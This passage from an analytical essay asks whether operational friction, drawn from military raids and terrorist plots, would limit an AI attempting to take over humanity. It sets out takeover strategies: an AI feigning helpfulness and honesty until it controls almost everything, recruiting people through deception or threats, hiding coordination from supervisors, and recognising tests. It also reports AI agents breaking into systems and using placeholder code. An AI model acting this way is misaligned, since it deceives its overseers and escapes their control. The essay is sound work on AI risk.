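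The Tet plan was at the other extreme. It required South Vietnamese soldiers to stop fighting and civilians to revolt, which rehearsal could not have arranged. D-Day's aims were also ambitious, but most of them could be achieved late. D-Day would count as a failure if the Allies had needed every first-day objective on the first day, but the British took Bayeux a day late and the invasion continued.

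Eagle Claw is the main exception. Its aim was narrow and its target, the embassy, was fixed, but the operation was still very demanding because the route was long and every stage depended on the one before.

This reasoning risks being circular, because it is easy to call any objective demanding once an operation has failed to achieve it. But some of the evidence predates the results. The Israeli order of March 1967 required only that the enemy air force be paralysed, while Hanoi's plan already relied on an uprising, and Giap opposed the plan as premature. Bin Laden cancelled the Asian half of his plot because he thought it would be too hard to synchronise.

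Narrow aims also achieve less. The 1967 air strike still left Israel with a ground war to win, and Israel followed the pager attack with weeks of heavy bombing. The table therefore gives little reason to expect that a plan could be both as reliable as the air strike and as ambitious as the Tet Offensive.

### Which operations leave a record

Famous operations are not a random sample, because people remember spectacular successes and failures, and most plans are neither. *Countering Terrorism*, a book based partly on a dataset of jihadist plots, says that the attacks the public hears about are the tip of the iceberg and that failed and foiled plots are harder to study. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, found no earlier major study of failed terrorist attacks and no comprehensive unclassified list of them. Cancelled plans are even harder to find. The cancelled Asian half of the 9/11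 plot, for example, is public knowledge only because the Americans captured some of the plotters.

Successful and failed operations also leave different kinds of records. Failures often lead to official inquiries, such as the Holloway review and the 9/11 Commission, which list what went wrong, while successes lead to medals and memoirs. A successful operation may therefore look smoother than a failed one even if both had about as much friction. The Caracas raid, for example, looked much smoother before reporters described what had happened to the lead helicopter.

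*Special Operations and Strategy* describes a similar bias in writing about raids. Writers credit the raiders when a raid succeeds and blame conventional commanders for not knowing how to use them when it fails. The historian Mark Moyar, whose argument appears in The National Interest's *Disaster*, thinks the glamour and real heroism of special forces have protected their worst failures from scrutiny.

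Perrow points out that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B without checking the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Inquiries into secrecy have the same weakness. Suppose that nine in ten secret operations keep their teams apart and that this makes no difference to the result. An inquiry into ten failures would still find separated teams in about nine of them and would probably recommend more openness. The Holloway review avoids some of this problem because it traced how secrecy kept a particular fact from particular pilots.

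People can also decide afterwards what counted as success. At Son Tay in 1970, American raiders spent 26 minutes on the ground and carried out their plan almost perfectly, but North Vietnam had already moved the prisoners. McRaven still calls it the best modern example of a successful special operation. That makes sense if he is judging the raiders' skill, but the raid was meant to bring prisoners home. Verdicts on Tet similarly depend on which aim is used to judge it.

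### Base rates

Researchers have tried to correct for some of this by counting plots that never became attacks. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,201 premeditated property crimes and violent plots from 1990 to 2021 by extremists who had radicalised in the United States. Police foiled about half of them, and about 8 per cent failed because of a mistake, a faulty weapon or a change of target. In 43 per cent the attackers used their weapons, but only about 30 per cent achieved their immediate aim.

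| Type of plot | Foiled | Failed | Weapon used | Aim achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime | 14% | 9% | 77% | 76% |
| Violence against a few people | 41% | 7% | 52% | 46% |
| Mass-casualty attack | 64% | 8% | 28% | 9% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. A mass-casualty attack is one intended to kill or injure at least four people.

These figures support the argument about demanding objectives, since the more ambitious plots did much worse, mainly because the police discovered them first. After adjusting for other factors, Jensen and colleagues found that plots against soft targets had three times the odds of success, while bombings and assassination attempts had odds 82 per cent lower than other plots. Each additional connection to other extremists raised the odds by 26 per cent, but recruiting people for the plot cut them by 82 per cent. Other people may bring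 useful skills, but dealing with them risks discovery, as in Shapiro's dilemma.

The dataset leaves out 9/11 because the hijackers came from abroad. It also misses plots that people quietly abandoned, so the true success rate may be lower. But some foiled plots may never have been very dangerous. Dahl notes that organisations studying terrorism prosecutions think the government has exaggerated how many attacks it prevented.

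*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, counts 121 plots since 1993. Only 15 succeeded completely and another ten in part. Of the plotters classified as true or possible lone wolves, 63 per cent had some success. That figure exaggerates how much of a liability extra participants are, because the definition of a lone wolf excludes anyone who had face-to-face contact with someone he took for a fellow jihadist. It therefore leaves out a man who acts alone but confides in an undercover officer, and such a man is very likely to get caught. Jensen and colleagues found no significant effect from acting alone.

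*Simultaneous Attacks by Terrorist Organisations* comes closest to testing the effect of coordination itself. It estimates that up to a quarter of the attacks in two large databases may have been part of a simultaneous campaign, and finds that such attacks succeed more often and kill more people. However, as Jensen and colleagues point out, one of them, the Global Terrorism Database, omits foiled plots. The finding may therefore reflect what happens once attackers set out more than their chances of getting that far. Recent examples are also scarce in the West, where CTC Sentinel (2025) reports that complex coordinated attacks are becoming rare and lone attackers with knives or vehicles are more common.

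There seems to be no comparable list of successes and failures for large military strikes. The closest is a quick count on PBS of 19 recent hostage rescue attempts by American, British or French commandos. Fourteen freed at least some of the hostages, but nine of the 41 hostages died. Even if those 19 attempts were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. The count would include a mission like Eagle Claw as a failure but omit one that commanders cancelled before take-off.

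## Which frictions an AI would escape and which it would keep

An AI coordinator would not panic or need sleep, but it would still face incomplete information, bad weather and opponents who make their own decisions. The table sorts ten sources of friction from the earlier cases into four groups. Some placements are debatable, so the last column gives the circumstance most likely to change each one.

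| Source of friction | Group | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and fatigue | Specific to humans | The AI needs human helpers |
| Rivalry over rank, credit and budgets | Specific to humans | AIs from different developers have to cooperate |
| Misread orders | Reduced for an AI | The order leaves something important unsaid |
| Divergent aims | Reduced for an AI | Copies want things for themselves |
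| Secrecy against coordination | Shared by any coordinator | The AI has computers that nobody else can inspect |
| Wrong or missing information | Shared by any coordinator | The targets are fixed and easy to observe |
| Weather and breakdown | Shared by any coordinator | Everything happens inside computers |
| Plans that nobody can rehearse in full | Shared by any coordinator | Simulation becomes very accurate |
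| The opponent's response | Shared by any coordinator | The opponent has no time or options left |
| Faults shared by copies | New with AI | The AI uses several different models |

### Fear, fatigue and rivalry

Four of al Qaeda's recruits backed out before 11 September 2001, and American commanders in 1991 began to lose track of their units after four days with little sleep. Software does not back out or get tired. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolutionary pressures on software copies of human minds would favour groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that such a group might have an advantage in war, because individual losses would not matter as long as the whole could recover.

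Leaders also hold back for fear of losing what they have. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to take over the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both at times favoured a preventive war. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, attributes such restraint partly to caution. An AI might accept an even chance of doubling or losing everything it has, which few people would.

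If so, friction would deter an AI less than it deters people, and the AI might attempt an operation at odds that a human planner would refuse. That would make an attempt more likely without improving its chance of success. How much friction deters an AI also depends on what the AI wants. An AI with modest aims would have as much reason for caution as a person, and one that expected its odds to improve would have a reason to wait.

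Fear can also be useful. Off Omaha beach, officers worried by the waves refused to launch their tanks, and most of those tanks got ashore. An AI without fear would need another way to notice that it should stop. When Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, they often continued despite signs that something was wrong.

Rivalry between the American services before the 1980 hostage rescue was partly about who would control what. Copies of one AI would have no separate careers or budgets to protect. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom argues that a movement with 60 per cent support might be able to defeat the other 40 per cent, but its members have to worry that a faction among them will then turn on the rest. He says an AI would not have this worry because it is "a coherent single entity".

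That assumption about the AI may not hold for thousands of agents that each see different information. They could still split if their goals differed.

### Orders that arrive as the coordinator meant them

Armies pass orders down a hierarchy because a commander can direct only a few people at once. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre notes that each level of an army usually combines three to five units from the level below, and that a squad is about the size of a sports team. He attributes both to the limits of human cognition. A hundred human players on one field would be chaos, but an AI could coordinate hundreds or thousands of units that move independently and react to one another.

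An order is less likely to be garbled if it passes through fewer levels of command. If every commander directs five subordinates, an order takes six steps to reach 10,000 recipients at the bottom of the hierarchy. With a 3 per cent chance of distortion at each step, about 83 per cent of them receive it intact. If a coordinator could address them all directly, 97 per cent would receive it intact.

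Scharre thinks that swarms covering a whole battlefield are probably decades away, if they come at all. When he was writing, most mass drone attacks used drones that did not respond to each other. He wrote before the agent teams of 2025 and 2026, so swarms may arrive sooner than he estimated, though writing software is very different from moving thousands of machines around a battlefield.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects much more. In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central AI would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learned. The copies would share their internal representations directly instead of using words, so Patel predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He is describing future AIs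 that can do almost anything a person can, and he is only 25 per cent sure that his picture is roughly right.

Today's agents are far from this. In the experiments with shared bookings, agents often placed orders before reading messages that other agents had already sent. Patel also suggests in a footnote that something like words could still be useful, because a sender who has to compress information into a short message must first work out what matters.

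Orders would still be incomplete even if they were transmitted perfectly. Economists make a similar point about contracts, which cannot provide for everything that might happen. When Jarred Sumner told his agents to get the Bun code to compile, for example, they received the order correctly but filled the program with empty placeholders.

Patel could answer that a copy of the coordinator would know what the coordinator had meant, which would be an advantage over a junior officer guessing at a general's intentions. But the instrument carrying out the order would have to be able to run such a copy, and a pager or a cheap drone can't.

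An AI might avoid some coordination altogether by thinking faster instead of dividing the work among copies of itself. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of another chapter of Bostrom's book, says that electronic components could be ten million times faster than neurons. The summary suggests that one very fast mind could do anything a comparable group could, without having to communicate. That would help more with planning than with carrying out a plan that needs people or machines in many places.

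### Whether copies would want the same thing

Patel says that his AI firm would have no principal-agent problem among its staff, since every manager would be a copy of the same mind. Bostrom and Shulman make a narrower claim, that copies have identical motives if their goals are "non-indexical", which means that the goals don't refer to whoever has them. If an AI wants a certain company to prosper, its copies will want that too. But if it wants power for itself, each copy will want its own power, and the copies may become rivals.

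A goal can be indexical, meaning that it refers to the agent that holds it, without being selfish. The coders in the sepsis experiment were copies of one model, but each was responsible for its own part of the program, and the overall result suffered.

Copies can also diverge as they learn different things. Patel's central AI would deal with this by regularly reabsorbing them, but that requires a connection, which a copy that has to stay hidden may not be able to keep.

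If the AI wanted agents better suited to a job than copies of itself, it would have to train them, and it would face the same problem its developers had in making an AI loyal. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* observes that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people, but argues that with enough understanding, AI could eventually become a much more reliable delegate than any human. A misaligned AI would probably come from the period before anyone had that understanding. It might gain the understanding before its makers did, but it could not take its new agents' loyalty for granted.

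AIs with different aims would have to bargain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that intelligence alone does not guarantee a deal. Two sides may both prefer several possible deals to a fight, but disagree about which deal is best and end up with none. If each side holds out for its favourite half the time, and neither knows when the other will, they clash in a quarter of cases. On this view, Kennedy and Khrushchev could still have gone to war over Cuba even if both had been superintelligent.

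Bostrom and Shulman partly agree. They describe "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement, and think AI would be more clearly useful for enforcing deals than for reaching them. Both sides would have to be sure that the bot had no hidden flaw favouring the other. Punishing a cheat may also be harder among AIs than among people, because a program might copy itself somewhere else, while a person has one body and can't easily disappear.

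Patel admits that the principal-agent problem would get worse in one place, between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and its human shareholders, who would know almost nothing. The managers could cooperate very well with each other and still not do what the owners wanted, so this friction would hurt the owners without hindering a hostile AI.

### What any coordinator would keep

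Gardner (2024) argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that new sensors, networks, computers and autonomous machines seem to reduce some kinds of friction while worsening others and perhaps adding new ones. According to an abstract of the article, friction will remain part of war as long as humans are involved. Like Watts's evidence, this leaves open how much friction a force without humans would face.

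Watts has another argument, which does not rely on human weakness. In his 2004 preface, he describes every participant in war, from a state down to a single fighter, as a complex adaptive system, one that changes its behaviour in response to the others. An AI and its opponents would both fit that description.

In *Information Technology and Military Power*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that the value of digital systems to an army depends heavily on the people who use, adapt and administer them. Taylor Grossman, introducing a scholarly roundtable on the book, notes that cynicism about military technology goes back at least to early reactions to the machine gun. Both sides of this argument can use that example. By Scharre's figures, Napoleonic defenders could fire about two shots at each soldier crossing open ground, while defenders in 1916 could fire 200. The doubters were badly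 wrong about the weapon, but armies needed three and a half years of war to adapt their tactics to it.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports a similar view from interviews with national security experts. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told the interviewers that the effect of AI on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it. He said a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

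This kind of friction mostly affects human organisations that adopt AI, so it is weaker evidence about an AI that acts for itself. Such an AI would not have to persuade generals to trust computers, but its opponents might, which would add to their friction.

It is less clear whether an AI would escape the difficulty of keeping secrets. Software can't boast to visitors, as bin Laden did, but an AI's copies usually exchange messages and reason on computers owned by somebody else, who can record both. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI inspectors could examine everything on a private computer, report whether a crime was under way and then discard their memories of the rest. Nobody can search a human conspirator's mind like that, so an AI working under supervision might find it harder to coordinate in secret than a human group would.

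Pruet and colleagues point out that AI may also make it easier to work out secrets from information that nobody thought to protect. Anne Neuberger, an expert they quote, worried that enemies would find American forces because those forces operate in recognisable patterns. An attacker with thousands of instruments leaves more of these clues than one with a dozen. But work inside a small data centre may be almost invisible from outside. Pruet and colleagues think secrets could become both easier to discover and easier to create.

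More data would not necessarily give an AI the right information. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, think that war is increasingly a fight against a "one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy". *1+1 ≠ 2*, an essay on military technology, uses the term "digital friction" for the problems that arise when carefully engineered algorithms meet unexpected conditions in war. The people who sent the signal to Hezbollah's pagers knew the devices worked, but not who was holding each one.

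Even Patel does not expect perfect internal communication to prevent mistakes about the outside world. He accepts that an automated firm would still need profits and losses to detect when its plans no longer matched what customers wanted. A coordinator planning a single strike would not get such feedback until it was too late to use.

Weather and mechanical breakdowns would affect an AI's machines as they affect anyone's. Poor communication causes some of the problems that seem to come from bad weather, though. On the 1980 Tehran rescue attempt, for example, warnings about dust never reached the pilots. An AI would be less likely to fail to pass on such warnings, but it would still have had to fly through the dust or wait for it to clear.

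The limits of rehearsal matter because modern AI learns so much by practice. Pruet and colleagues conclude from AI's recent history that deep learning will master any challenge where someone can measure success, given enough computing power and data. A program can play millions of games of Go and learn from the results. Nobody can measure success at overthrowing humanity except in a simulation, and a simulation includes only what its designer thought to put in. CrowdStrike's 12 automated tests all passed because they, too, covered only what their designers had thought to include.

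Greater intelligence should help most in dealing with the opponent's response. Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably judge the consequences. Some moves look attractive but turn out, several moves later, to be traps. If one side can see that far ahead and the other can't, the first can set traps that the second has no way to avoid. Stockfish has a similar advantage in chess.

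However, in war every step is uncertain, which limits how far ahead anyone can see. Suppose a planner predicts each step with 90 per cent accuracy, and one wrong prediction spoils the rest. It can look six steps ahead and still probably be right about all of them. With 95 per cent accuracy, it can look 13 steps ahead. Halving the error rate roughly doubles how far ahead the planner can see, which would be a large advantage over a human opponent but would still fall far short of foreseeing the whole war.

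### Faults that copies share

Copies of an AI can share errors of judgement as well as technical faults, so asking another copy for a second opinion may be of little use. Common-cause failures also happen in human operations. A current pushed almost every boat off course at Omaha, but the crews did not all think alike. At least some of Hanoi's officers doubted the plan for the Tet Offensive, although their doubts had little effect.

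Opponents could exploit the fact that an AI's copies are identical. Bostrom and Shulman point out that anyone with an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it, find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack and then use that attack against the whole "copy clan". They also think many identical agents would provide plenty of data for predicting how the rest will behave.

While people have a copy of an AI, they have the unusual advantage of being able to test it repeatedly in the same situation. Nobody could put Mohamed Atta through the same morning repeatedly, but Anthropic's researchers have replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with different evidence to see what the model would do. An AI can't copy its human opponents, however well it learns to predict them. People's advantage shrinks if the AI recognises a test or has changed since it was copied.

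The AI could guard against shared faults by using several different models instead of copies of itself. But those models might have different goals and interpret its messages differently, so it would lose some of the advantages of using copies. It looks difficult to get models that agree closely with the AI and also fail largely independently of it.

### The argument from numbers

Someone who expects an AI to win could accept all of this and reply that it would have enough advantages to win anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, makes that argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He does not assume superintelligence. Instead, he supposes that it takes 10^30 calculations to train the first AI with roughly human abilities, and 10^14 calculations per second to run one copy:

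10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more copies. Karnofsky thinks a population of human-like minds this large would threaten civilisation if it wanted to disempower everyone else.

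His figures assume such an AI arrives in about 2036. He says a later date would make them larger, so an earlier one would presumably make them smaller.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and he says in a footnote that they would have many ways to coordinate, such as sending each other email. In the 2026 experiments, agents could easily send messages, but larger teams often left more of their agents idle. 300 million AI copies may therefore be much less formidable than 300 million people with a shared purpose and working institutions.

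By 2025 Karnofsky was giving coordination more weight. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would involve getting AIs at different companies to work together. But he still thought humanity would be in great trouble if nearly all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

His case is stronger if one compares the friction on each side, because human opponents would still have all the old problems. Even a fairly disorganised group of AIs might have time to recover from its mistakes against a government as confused as the American one was on the morning of 11 September 2001.

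How much an AI gains by escaping human friction depends on what share of all friction is human. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing and ruining the plan. The plan succeeds about 36 per cent of the time. If human weaknesses cause four fifths of the failures at each step and an AI avoids them all, the chance of success rises to 82 per cent. If they cause only two fifths, it rises to 54 per cent.

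The AI might also need a much longer plan, because defeating all of humanity is a far larger task than any of the eight operations from D-Day to Caracas. Even with only a 1 per cent chance of failure at each step, a plan of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, which is almost the same as the human planner's original chance of success. The size of the task could therefore cancel most of the AI's advantage.

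Karnofsky's best reply is that the AI might not need an operation at all. In the interview he says that, in many ways, its best strategy would be to do nothing suspicious, to be helpful and honest while people gave it more and more responsibility, and to act only once it was already running almost everything. It would then have little to synchronise and much less risk of failure. This is a serious objection to taking comfort from the record of military operations, because their friction came mostly from having to do many difficult things in a short time.

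Waiting is also risky. Israel had to detonate its sabotaged pagers early because Hezbollah was close to discovering the sabotage, and an AI would also have to avoid discovery for as long as it waited. Developers also regularly retrain and replace their models, so an AI that waited would need its successors to share its aims, although it might have no say in how people trained them.

### What the sorting depends on

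If an AI has to work through people, most of the human frictions return. Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises. Those people could lose their nerve or tell someone. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of giving the plan away, the secret has about a 90 per cent chance of holding with five helpers but only 36 per cent with 50. People who don't know what they are part of are less likely to talk, but, like the truck drivers in Ukraine's drone raid, they can't adjust if something goes wrong. These frictions matter less as robots become able to do more of the work.

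The amount of friction also depends greatly on whether the AI's agents share its aims. A group of copies with the same non-indexical goal might escape most of the troubles in Shapiro's account of terrorist groups. An alliance of AIs trained by competing companies could have nearly all of them, plus some that human groups don't. Present evidence does not settle which case is more likely. Copies of current models often do worse together than one does alone, even when they work towards the same goal, which suggests that shared aims are necessary but not sufficient for good coordination.

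An AI could use simulation to fix only the flaws that the simulator reproduces, however many times it ran the simulation. Suppose a plan has ten hidden flaws, each with a 30 per cent chance of ruining it. If the simulator reproduces nine of them, the AI can fix those nine, and the plan then has a 70 per cent chance of success. If it reproduces only seven, the chance is 34 per cent. Simulators should be most accurate for machines and computer networks, where engineers know the rules. They are likely to be least accurate for the behaviour of frightened people in an unprecedented situation, such as a takeover attempt.

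An AI's advantage would also depend on whether the defenders had AI of their own. Scharre warns that large swarms could overwhelm human defenders' ability to think, but another AI might keep up with them. The advantage would then shrink, as Watts expected the advantage from the fighter pilots' data link to do. In the interview, Karnofsky describes a hopeful case where responsible companies use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones, and observes that the side with 90 per cent of the resources usually wins.

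But in his 2022 essay, Karnofsky imagines that the AIs people turned to for help might be working with the attackers. Even a loyal AI could share the attacker's blind spots if both came from the same model, or be fooled by the attacker's reasoning, like the monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Defenders would therefore be safer relying on several different models. They would have some trouble coordinating these models, but they could supervise them openly, which a hidden attacker could not do.
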